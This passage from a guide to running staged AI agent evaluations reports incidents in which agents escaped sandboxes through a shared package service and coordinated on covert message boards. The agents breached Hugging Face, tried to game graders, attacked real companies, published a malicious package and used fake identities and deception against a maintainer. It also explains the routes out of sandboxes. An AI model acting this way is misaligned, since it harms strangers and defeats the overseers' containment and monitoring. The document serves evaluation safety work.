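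| 3. Reading | Fetch requests to three real documentation sites; the sandbox resets again | Hosting company, accounts and money | Does real documentation help, and does the agent try to send anything out? | It leaks confidential details in its requests |
| 4. Publishing | Writing to the real hosting company, through an account the tester supplied | Money, as test credit | Does it use the account only for the task? | It publishes harmful material, or attacks others from the rented server |
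| 5. Spending | $20 of real money | Nothing | Does it keep to the budget and buy only what the task needs? | It commits the tester to charges that the cap doesn't cover |
| 6. Registering | Sign-up at the same company, with an email address the tester supplied | Nothing | Can it register unaided, and does it do so honestly? | It impersonates a real person, or opens accounts the tester can't close |
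| 7. Running on | One 24-hour run with private notes, an automatic monitor and no person watching | Nothing | Does it stay within scope, and does everything end on command? | Programs it started survive the shutdown |

Stage 2 is for testing combinations of access. The simulated network stays on while the evaluator tries all eight combinations of accounts, money and persistence switched on or off, which takes 400 runs at 50 per combination. The evaluator then returns persistence to its lowest setting so that memory doesn't confuse the results when the agent first uses real websites.

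Stage 4 breaks the rule of changing one thing at a time because permission to write to the hosting company is useless without an account there. A rented server also has its own internet connection, which the sandbox's rules don't cover. Unless the hosting company restricts that connection, an agent with limited write access could use the server to reach the open internet. The evaluator should arrange this restriction with the company before the stage begins.

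The agent gets real money before it can create its own accounts, because the evaluator would bear a loss of $20, whereas a false identity could deceive other people. If the cap is on a payment card, the evaluator should check that the card refuses charges above the cap, since a warning would come too late. No stage includes the open internet, uncapped money or state shared between agents, because this task needs none of them. Evaluators would rarely learn anything from an uncapped budget that they couldn't learn from a higher cap.

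Each stage also needs a written description precise enough for software to enforce. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) proposes that an agent should start with no access and receive narrow, revocable grants for each task. Each grant specifies a destination, the kind of data the agent may share and the purpose. For stage 4, a grant might let the agent send website files to one upload address until six o'clock that evening, to publish the test site. Researchers have not yet settled how narrow these grants should be. If they are too narrow, the agent fails because it lacks a permission that any real user would have.

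*Securing AI testing environments*, the Australian guidance, adds that credentials should be short-lived and quick to revoke, and that testers should try out their emergency shutdown. METR also recommends launching one small run before a large batch. The description should state all four settings every time, including the closed ones. For example, Inspect's automatically generated configuration has no network access, but a custom configuration replaces it entirely, and the underlying software then allows outgoing connections unless the evaluator turns them off. Accounts and payment need their own lines because AISI's three axes leave them out.

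### How levels of autonomy differ

Published schemes for levels of agent autonomy mostly address a different question from a sequence of access stages, though the two look similar. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the lowest level, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request. At the highest, the user can only watch and, in an emergency, switch the agent off.

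The essay keeps the agent's model, tools and environment constant as autonomy rises, whereas a staged test mainly changes the environment. An agent that runs all day unsupervised with only a calculator is highly autonomous, but it has less reach, meaning fewer ways to affect the world, than a less autonomous agent that has many tools and keeps asking for advice. In the illustrative sequence, stages 3 to 6 extend the agent's reach, and only stage 7 mainly reduces supervision. An evaluator who relied on autonomy levels alone could give an agent a bank card and an open network without moving it up a level.

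The essay also proposes certificates that set the highest level of autonomy at which a particular agent may operate. A change to the agent's tools or environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer has to renew it. By that reasoning, a pass at one stage can't serve as a certificate for the next, because every new stage changes the environment.

To measure autonomy, the essay suggests starting with no help from the user and adding more in each round until the agent reaches a set success rate. This reverses a cautious sequence, because the agent acts alone first. It would suit stage 2, which is a closed environment where the essay accepts that even fully autonomous agents may be justified, but it would be a poor way to begin on real systems. The method does guard against underrating an agent that needs only a little help. An agent that earns money alone may look more dangerous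 than one that fails without a user's approval, but the risks are similar if that approval takes a single click.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) advises organisations deploying agents to introduce capabilities progressively and to increase autonomy only as their confidence and safeguards mature. An organisation following this advice wants a useful product and can stop expanding access once it has one. Evaluators are looking for failures, often with the model's safeguards off, so they may need to test access that no sensible company would give its customers' agents. They also need that access only until they have answered the stage's question, whereas a company grants access for continued use.

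## Checking that a closed stage is closed

If the sandbox in a sealed first stage has an unknown way out, the agent gets internet access before it has met any condition for access, often with its safeguards switched off. The results also become unreliable. An agent that can look up answers may score higher than its skill allows, and an evaluator who thinks the network is closed may misread what the agent does.

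In 2026, two test environments turned out to be open although the people using them believed they were closed. At OpenAI, agents broke out through a service the company had left within their reach. At the testing company Irregular, the environment had a working internet connection by mistake.

### The package service at OpenAI

OpenAI measures its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which the agent has to use a particular weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a flag. OpenAI ran these tasks in sandboxes with no direct internet connection. Because agents often need to install software, the sandboxes could reach Artifactory, a commercial package service that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory downloaded packages from the internet and passed them to the sandboxes.

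According to its technical report, OpenAI chose this arrangement to keep sandboxes from contacting public package sites directly and to make installation more reliable. It gave sandboxes much narrower access than a general internet connection would, but the service itself could reach the internet, and many sandboxes used it with the same login.

On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach because its network was closed. It tried to get the files through the package service. The attempt failed but left a file on the service. Four days later, another agent needed a missing database and wrote a note there asking whether any other agent had it. More agents found notes like this and added their own, until they were using the service as a message board. The login they used for installing packages also let them post notes,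 so they did not have to exploit a security flaw.

By 26 May, agents had also used information from the board to help find a flaw that let them reach the internet through the service. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity around then, but the leaders who handled the later security incident did not know how significant it was. In late June, agents gained administrator access to the service. On 4 July, they used the service so heavily that it stopped working, and OpenAI investigated.

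OpenAI withdrew the shared login, blocked the route agents had used to become administrators, and restricted the requests agents could make. It also rebuilt the service, which erased the message board. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

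The agents soon set up a new message board by writing messages in the names of folders. On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, so the agent went through the package service instead. The next day, an agent found working login details for 14 accounts at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The details were already exposed in a public dataset. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used these logins, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run code on 41 of the server workers behind its dataset service. They also downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI linked the breach to its agents a week later.

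OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox before the incident, OpenAI says in its summary. A check that looked only for a direct connection would have found none. The agents' route out had two steps:

sandbox → package service → internet

A second route connected agents that were supposed to work alone:

one sandbox → package service ← another sandbox

A sealed stage has to be closed to other runs as well as to the internet. To check this, the evaluator must list every system the sandbox can reach, then every system those can reach, and so on. If any chain ends at the internet, the sandbox is only as closed as the weakest system in that chain.

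### Tasks that could not be done

OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board.

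The agents that did use it were usually stuck. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22%, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The other 700 tasks made up the remaining 7%. The ratio of the two rates is

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47,

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Part of this gap may simply reflect time. An agent that solves its task can stop, while one that fails keeps working and has longer to find the board. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part.

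No model had solved 22% of ExploitGym's tasks. Some of these may still be possible, but many were probably broken. METR cites an estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the weakness that the task specifies. This share can be larger than 22% because OpenAI's scoring program checked only whether the agent submitted the right flag, so an agent could pass an impossible task by getting the flag some other way.

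Many agents already had the right flag because they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, but they wrongly assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI gives more weight to the explanation that they were looking for solutions online. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass tasks that they could not complete as intended.

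The tasks in May had the same problem, and at least one of them was impossible because the network was closed. If an evaluator runs a task designed for an open network in a sealed sandbox, the agent may have a reason to look for a way out. Evaluators who seal a stage should therefore also check that its tasks still work.

METR's findings have several limits. The team spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, so the account of how the first message board began in May comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions except where its report notes otherwise. The team could not run the internal research model behind most of the attack.

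The team had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. Those agents made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time, and the team could not rule out that the agents had lied. The message count is more reliable than the conclusions about motives, because it comes from a copy of the board itself, while the conclusions depend more on how the agents interpreted the transcripts.

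The team also found faked command results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the examples were small tests. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Whichever account is right, an evaluator who wants to know whether a sandbox contained the agent should also keep network records on a machine that the agent cannot reach.

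### The open environment at Irregular

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. All six runs had used Irregular's environment. Anthropic's prompt described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

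Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. An evaluator relying on agents' behaviour to reveal the open connection could have waited a very long time. Trying to connect to an outside machine from inside the sandbox would probably have revealed it in seconds. Anthropic says that carefully checking all internet paths before the evaluations would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Even a large review can miss cases. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, in an environment built by the same partner. It happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic's wider scan found no other cases as severe as these four.

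Other developers had used the same environment. OpenAI reported on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a real website after being given the same false information about internet access. Meta made a similar disclosure the next day, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026), and Fortune (2026) identified Irregular as the testing company. In a letter to Meta, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Meta attributes the model's internet access to Irregular's mistake, although the senator described it as unauthorised, which could suggest that the model escaped.

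In one scenario, the model had to help a malicious employee steal data from a fictional medium-sized company. Irregular had checked the company's name when designing the test, but missed a little-known real website with a matching domain. The instructions gave the company's name and internal addresses. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful the model targeted the real website.

Irregular traces the problem to this single scenario, but Anthropic reports that its first three incidents each arose in a different scenario. Changing one name would not have made the environment safe.

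### How the models reacted to real targets

Anthropic's first incident involved the matching name. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching its simulated target and found the real company online. It extracted login details and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Its written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the system as real in all four runs, but it did not stop. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

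In the third incident, an internal research model could not reach its target either, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the application's cloud account was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. In the second incident, by contrast, Claude Mythos 5 suspected early on that its target was real, but dismissed the suspicion and then published a malicious software package.

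The research model was the newest of the three, and Anthropic sees a possible sign that more advanced models respond better. But it warns that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. The models worked on different scenarios and saw different evidence. Even the model that stopped had already broken into a stranger's system, so evaluators cannot rely on a model's judgement to keep a stage closed.

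The false statement in the prompt also makes the models' conduct harder to interpret. An agent that attacks a real company may be ignoring its limits, or it may believe what the evaluator told it. But accurate information would not have solved the whole problem, because many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway.

### Whether the sandbox can hold the agent

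Anthropic's models used a connection that was already open, while some of OpenAI's agents also broke out of their sandbox. Researchers can study such escapes directly by letting a model attack a sandbox inside another sandbox.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of this kind, SandboxEscapeBench, built at AISI and the University of Oxford. The model works in a container with a deliberate weakness, inside a virtual machine with no known weaknesses. A flag is stored in the virtual machine, so the model can retrieve it only by leaving the container. A model that escapes the container is still cut off from the computer that runs the test. The benchmark has 18 tasks, all based on weaknesses that security researchers had already documented.

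The first results came in March 2026, when AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reported that advanced models reliably escaped through common configuration mistakes, but that none solved the hardest tasks. Marchand and colleagues later tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, and it escaped at least once in every task. They had given it a budget 40 times as large as in the original tests, so the improvement may not come entirely from the model.

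The benchmark measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses that the designers built into its sandboxes. It can't show whether another evaluator's sandbox has weaknesses. A high score is still a good reason not to rely on a container alone, and the paper recommends treating ordinary containers as insufficient by default. Another reason for caution is that, during development, models found four ways out that the designers had not intended.

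### The checks before a run

These cases suggest six checks. The evaluator should carry them out on the finished environment, with the settings that the real runs will use.

| Check | How to do it | The stage fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Routes to the internet | From inside the sandbox, try to contact an outside machine that the evaluator controls, both directly and through every service the sandbox can use | The outside machine receives anything |
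| Routes between runs | Leave a random string everywhere that one sandbox can write, then search for it from another | The second sandbox finds the string |
| Escape attempts | Put the sandbox inside a second one and have a strong model try to break out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds | The model leaves the inner sandbox |
| Solvable tasks | Run a known solution under the same restrictions that the agent will face | The solution does not work |
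| Names | Look up every company, domain and software package named in the scenario, shortly before the run | A name belongs to someone outside the test, or the agent could register it |
| Prompt | Compare every statement about the environment with the results of the other checks | A statement is false, or a limit appears only as a claim about what the agent can reach |

If the outside machine receives nothing, the network may be closed, or the test may be faulty. To find out which, the evaluator can briefly open the connection with no agent running and repeat the test. If the test works, the outside machine should then receive the message. The three failed attempts to get through OpenAI's rebuilt service show why a few ordinary requests are not enough. The evaluator also needs to know whether each service can fetch something from outside for an agent, and whether it stores anything that another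 agent could read.

The simplest way to deal with a risky service is to remove it. Evaluators can copy the software a task needs into the sandbox before the run. If they can't predict what an agent will need, they can give each run its own copy of a package collection, with no outside connection and no shared login. This takes more storage and preparation, and an agent may still fail because a package is missing. In response to the breach, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment where these evaluations ran. It now bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another system, apart from a cached service for specific workflows. It is also adding separate network controls around the sandbox and around the wider group of machines, so one failure does not open both.

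Anthropic already asks outside testers to let the model probe its own sandbox. The main difficulty is knowing how much probing is enough. If a model escapes once in 1,000 attempts on average, and the attempts are independent, the tester needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing an escape. The attempts should also be as long as the longest real run, because models in SandboxEscapeBench escaped more often when they had larger budgets.

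A model that doesn't escape may have found no weakness, or it may have refused or given up early. To tell the difference, the tester can add a known weakness to a copy of the sandbox, as SandboxEscapeBench does, and see whether the model finds it. If the model misses it, its failure to escape from the real sandbox is poor evidence that the sandbox is secure. Finding it shows only that the model was looking for weaknesses, and the model may still miss a subtler one.

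**Checking that tasks work.** Marchand and colleagues wrote a reference solution for each task and gave it to the model, to confirm that the task could be solved and that the software around it worked. An evaluator should repeat this check after closing the network, since the closure can break a task that worked before. The solution must also use the intended method, because a correct flag obtained in some other way shows only that the task has a shortcut.

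Some valuable tasks have no known solution, particularly those meant to measure skills beyond the best human experts. Removing them would make the test safer but could hide how capable the model is. An evaluator can keep them in a separate batch, with smaller budgets and closer supervision, and allow the agent to report that a task seems impossible. OpenAI is now training its models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken. An agent should not lose points for doing so, or it will have the same incentive to cheat as the agents on the message board.

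**Choosing domain names.** Evaluators can avoid some of the rechecking that Irregular recommends by using domain endings such as ".test" and ".example", which are reserved for testing and documentation, so nobody can register names under them. These endings make the scenario look artificial, however. Evaluators who want a realistic name can register the domain themselves and keep control of it for as long as the test is in use.

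**Writing the prompt.** The prompt should state limits as instructions rather than as claims about the environment. It should also tell the agent what to do if it can't reach its target or finds a system that looks real, because Anthropic's first and third incidents began in these situations. Anthropic's prompts had not limited where Claude could look for the flag. A suitable instruction would be to stop and report the problem, without testing whether the other system is real.

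When a developer and an outside tester share the work, both need to see the results of these checks. Anthropic wrote its prompt assuming the network was closed, but Irregular supplied an environment where it was open. A shared description of the settings would help them notice this kind of mismatch, but only a connection test can show whether the description is correct.

The evaluator should repeat the checks after any change to the environment, including a repair. OpenAI's repair in July blocked a known way of becoming an administrator, but the rebuilt service could still fetch material from the internet, and agents found another way to use it. Erasing the message board also did not remove what the research model had learned. OpenAI had trained the model during the weeks when agents were using the first board, and unauthorised data sharing between agents had risen sharply over one of the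 training runs that contributed to the model. After a closed stage has leaked, the evaluator should test the repaired sandbox against the current model and treat findings from the affected runs as evidence about an open stage.

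## Opening the network

Once an evaluator has confirmed that the network is closed, they can open part of it in the next stage. In July 2026, AISI gave agents open internet access so they could download tools, and some agents used it to deceive strangers. Narrower access could have provided many of the same tools, but it would have made the test less like a real attack.

### Settings between closed and open

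| Setting | What the agent gets | What the test keeps | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated internet | Responses from software that imitates websites | Posting, registering and other actions, with no outsiders involved | Accuracy, and sometimes the agent's belief that the sites are real |
| Recorded pages | Saved copies of real pages | Real content, identical in every run | Pages nobody saved, and anything interactive |
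| Mirrored package store | A local copy of a software collection | Installation of common tools | Missing packages and new releases |
| Filtering proxy with an allowlist | A live connection to named sites | Current content from those sites | Free exploration of the web |
| Reading without writing | Pages and files, but no way to submit anything | Research | Forms, accounts, messages and some downloads |
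| Rate limits | A capped number of requests or amount of data | Every kind of action | Large downloads and wide scans |

Evaluators can simulate the internet by programming a copy of a particular service, which behaves consistently but handles only the actions they anticipated. They can also have a language model write a response to whatever the agent does, as AISI does with a tool called Petri. The model can answer any request, but it can make mistakes that a real website would not, such as giving the wrong hash for a file (a short code computed from the file's contents). *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI's report on a test of an OpenAI model, says the testers gave the simulating model simple tools to get such details right.

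Recorded pages make it easier to compare models, because every agent sees the same web. However, an agent that takes an unexpected route soon reaches a page that nobody saved. More capable agents may take such routes more often, so the recording could hide the skill the evaluator wants to measure.

A mirrored package store avoids the live connection that agents exploited at OpenAI, but agents may still look for somewhere to ask for help. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated the beginning of that incident offline. Agents that could not finish their task asked for help on a message board listed in their configuration, although nobody had told them to use it. When the configuration listed a package mirror instead, none of 70 agents posted. That is encouraging, but 70 agents are too few to rule out a posting rate of about 4%.

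A filtering proxy is a server that all the sandbox's traffic has to pass through. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a simple proxy can see which site the agent contacts but not which page it requests or what it sends. To check those details, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, which means replacing the site's security certificate with its own.

A decrypting proxy replaces a site's certificate with its own, which can confuse an agent about whether it has reached the real site. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 took a genuine-looking certificate as proof that it had reached the real GitHub. An agent that reasons this way could see a proxy's certificate on a real site and conclude that the site is fake. Evaluators who use a decrypting proxy should therefore tell the agent about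 the proxy and that the sites behind it are real.

### Why reading and writing are hard to separate

Web browsers mainly use GET requests, which normally fetch a page, and POST requests, which normally submit something. Blocking POST is an imperfect way to let an agent read without writing. Git, the standard tool for sharing code, uses POST even to download a project, so a simple block stops some harmless reading. The block also lets some writing through, because some websites act on GET requests, as when someone confirms a new account by clicking a link in an email.

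Rate limits reduce how much an agent can leak through the addresses it requests. Suppose that a proxy allows 100 requests an hour and that each address can hold 2,000 characters drawn from a set of 64. Each character carries log₂ 64 = 6 bits, so one address carries 12,000 bits, or 1,500 bytes. In 24 hours the agent could send

100 × 24 × 1,500 = 3,600,000 bytes.

This is too little to copy a large database, but enough to copy well over 100,000 passwords. An evaluator worried about leaks should keep secrets out of the sandbox rather than rely on the rate limit.

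An agent with read access can also find credentials that let it write. In AISI's July test, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found and used a GitHub access token that another agent had left in public. A read-only proxy would still have let the agent find the token, but should have stopped it from posting with it.

Many useful reference sites let visitors contribute. According to TechSpot, OpenAI agents turned DseWiki, an obscure German-language programming wiki, into a bulletin board for sharing answers and ways to avoid detection. Researchers reconstructed around 18,000 posts from about six weeks of activity. An evaluator might reasonably allowlist a programming wiki for its documentation without considering that agents could use it to communicate with each other.

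An agent that publishes something can affect strangers quickly. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the malicious package Mythos 5 published in one of Anthropic's incidents was available for roughly an hour, during which 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Removing the package afterwards could not undo those downloads and runs.

### AISI's test of July 2026

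AISI's test is the best-documented case of an evaluator deliberately opening the network. It compared an existing cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, with a new one. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs, including 43 with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the agents had to break into three connected environments and retrieve a final flag. The prompt identified the networks they could attack and several systems that were out of scope, but did not explain how they could use the internet. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

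Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI says the actions came mainly from one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

That agent searched GitHub for words related to its task and found a project that it mistakenly connected with the exercise. It then attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software to reach the people or systems that use it. The agent proposed a change containing malicious code, researched the project's maintainers, and used several fake identities it had created to press a maintainer to accept the change. It also sent emails and files to real people, and planted hidden instructions for AI coding tools.

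The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces more of AISI's technical report. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. It then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the code. According to a summary of its reasoning, the agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting the review so that the accounts would not look coordinated. The report's timeline of these events covers 34.5 hours. The agent also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, and considered continuing under a new identity.

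The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and ran it in an isolated environment, which the agent briefly had access to. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that several cases came close to it and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

The two GPT-5.6 Sol actions were less serious. Besides using the token, the agent registered accounts with outside network providers and made a server in its test environment reachable from the public internet. OpenAI says the server did not work as the agent intended and that there is no evidence that any outside system contacted it. The episode still shows that an agent with an outgoing connection can make its environment reachable from outside, so evaluators need to monitor traffic in both directions.

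AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff then ended all the runs. The traffic came from Tor, an anonymity network that the Mythos 5 agent was using to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent also tried to get around request limits. An evaluator who wants a rate limit should enforce it at their own proxy rather than rely on websites' limits.

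### Why it happened

AISI lists several contributing factors, including the difficulty of the task and a mistake in the prompt that, in some runs, led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope. Impossible tasks had also encouraged agents at OpenAI to misbehave. But the mistake can't be the whole explanation, because some of AISI's agents acted in the same way when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

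AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. AISI says it was previously unclear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions. It also had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation in real time.

AISI's most important admission is that it did not review its old judgement about internet access quickly enough as models improved. It already had some reason to do so. On 21 July, four days before the out-of-scope actions began, AISI published a finding that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating on a test is much less serious than attacking a third party, but it shows that models look for routes their testers did not intend.

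Willison was surprised that AISI had no network sandboxing, and found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that the classifiers were also off. AISI says it did not anticipate the attacks. Some of Willison's criticism may rely on hindsight, but AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it knew how to restrict access.

AISI's stated purpose for the connection was to let agents download tools, which mostly requires only read access. A package mirror and a read-only allowlist would have supplied many of those tools while blocking the registrations, messages and uploads behind the worst actions. Rate limits alone would have done little, because the Mythos 5 agent needed only a few accounts, some messages and a handful of file transfers, spread over more than a day.

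### Whether the agent knew its target was real

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas". If it sincerely believed they were part of the simulation, clearer information might have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI tested this by recreating the situation with simulated tools that had no internet connection.

In long runs, the harness periodically replaces the agent's earlier work with a summary so the model does not run out of space. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information to it, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person and that the internet was live. They then either let Mythos 5 continue or asked it direct questions about the situation.

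With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. When the researchers let it continue the task instead, it kept attacking in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%).

An instruction therefore helps a great deal, but 12% is far too high for a stage that involves real people. The rate could be lower in practice, since evaluators would normally put such a rule in the prompt rather than in a summary. Asking the model whether an action is acceptable is also a poor test of what it will do. Five other models also often attacked when the researchers let them continue the task, even though they answered in separate trials from the same starting point that attacking would harm a real person.

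The researchers describe Mythos 5's thinking as a form of "motivated reasoning". For instance, it often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, a conclusion that would have allowed the attack to continue. They admit that their evidence for the cause is indirect, because they rely on the model's own statements and lack details of its training.

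### How AISI has tested since

AISI next examined the same behaviour without a live connection, using 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent working on a cybersecurity challenge could attack an unrelated outsider. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Three newer Claude models did so in at most 1% of runs, although this may partly be because they were better at recognising alignment tests.

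When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, its stated reasons were mainly practical obstacles. In one run, it could not send email because the network blocked the connection, and a CAPTCHA kept it from opening a GitHub account. These barriers evidently worked, but a low attack rate under tight restrictions may therefore reflect the restrictions rather than the model's caution. Before opening the network further, an evaluator should read the transcripts to find out why the agent stopped.

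The simulation worked less well for GPT-6 Astra, which stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other models in less than 10%. AISI ran this test before GPT-6 Astra's release, and *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) stresses that the model took no real-world actions. The simulation prevented such actions, but it also makes it hard to know what GPT-6 Astra would have done on a network it believed was real.

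AISI worked on its security with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre before resuming most of its evaluations around 1 October. Two months later it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, which represents a company network with no deliberately planted way in. The abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that cyber safeguards were off but does not state what internet access the models had. Summaries of such tests should include both details because readers need them to judge how the result applies to attackers outside the test.

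AISI has also shared the July transcripts with METR for an independent review, but METR does not appear to have published one as of early December. On 2 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) linked to METR's investigation of the OpenAI breach, but to AISI's own investigation of the July incident. For now, the public account of the July incident comes mainly from AISI and the companies whose models it was testing.

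### The dispute over internet access

Irregular defends controlled internet access because closed tests lose realism. If a closed test underestimates a model, the harm after release could be much greater than any accident during testing. Irregular also believes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents like its own, though it warns that this may stop being true as models improve.

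AISI now requires a justification each time it grants internet access, and Anthropic starts from no access, but neither rules it out. Irregular asks for controlled access rather than an open connection for every test. The three disagree mainly about how much access to start with and how much evidence an evaluator needs before opening the network.

Irregular's own incident is weaker evidence against its position than AISI's. Irregular's environment was online by mistake, which is a reason for better checks but little evidence about access that an evaluator plans and controls. AISI's connection was deliberate, but it was open and had no purpose-built monitor. Neither case shows what happens with a narrow allowlist, a proxy that blocks writing, and someone watching.

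Much of the disagreement is about what the internet adds to a particular test. If agents need software and documentation, evaluators can usually provide copies. Copies aren't enough if the test involves researching a target, renting servers or contacting people, because those activities are part of the skill being tested. Evaluators can simulate them or recruit organisations that agree to take part, but the newest models may recognise a simulation, and a willing target may be better prepared than a typical victim.

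An evaluator can check how much a live connection matters by running the same tasks twice, once with local copies and once with read-only access to a few sites. If the scores are similar, the live connection probably adds little for those tasks. If the closed score is much lower, the evaluator can check the log of blocked requests to see what agents tried to reach, then copy the missing material or add a site to the list of allowed sites. The comparison works less well for rare skills, because a few successes in hundreds of runs could be due to chance.

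A written justification for access should state what the agent needs, why a copy would not be enough, and which requests the proxy will allow. *Securing AI testing environments* recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its network access, and warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The justification should also name the model it covers and expire when a more capable one arrives, so that evaluators have to reconsider the risk before opening the network again.

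## Letting agents create accounts and spend money

An agent can often open an account without paying, so blocking payments does not necessarily block accounts. One example is the second of Anthropic's July 2026 incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software.

### How Mythos 5 got its account

The agent thought that the fictional company it was attacking would install the package. To publish it, the agent needed a PyPI account, and each thing it needed seemed to depend on another:

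PyPI account → email address → phone number → money

Anthropic reports that the agent searched unsuccessfully for a free phone number service, then tried and failed to get money in several ways. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a summary of Anthropic's longer September assessment, adds that the agent tried to use a payment company's credentials and searched for cryptocurrency. Finally, the agent went back a step and found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. It registered with an address from that provider, so it no longer needed a phone number or money.

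Anthropic first reported that the package stayed online for about an hour, while noze reported about 90 minutes. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that ran it belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One of them exposed its own login details, which the agent used to get further into that company's systems. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package, and the agent was preparing another when its session timed out.

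The agent needed money for only one of the possible routes. If the available email providers cost *c*₁, *c*₂, … to join, then the least an agent must spend to get an address is

min(*c*₁, *c*₂, …).

If even one provider is free, a spending limit of zero does not stop the agent. Evaluators can rarely prove that no free route exists, because they would have to search the whole internet for one. They can more easily control the last step, for example by letting the agent download packages from a registry but not register or publish there. An evaluator who opens the whole network should assume that the agent can create accounts on every service that is free to join.

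Blocking payments can still give evaluators a useful warning. Mythos 5 looked for money before it had an account, so a monitor that ended the run at the model's first attempt to find money would have prevented the publication. Continuing the run after a block is risky. noze reports that when Anthropic later replayed parts of the incident and blocked the model's actions, Mythos 5 systematically tried variants of the same action to get around the block.

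### Ways to give an agent an account

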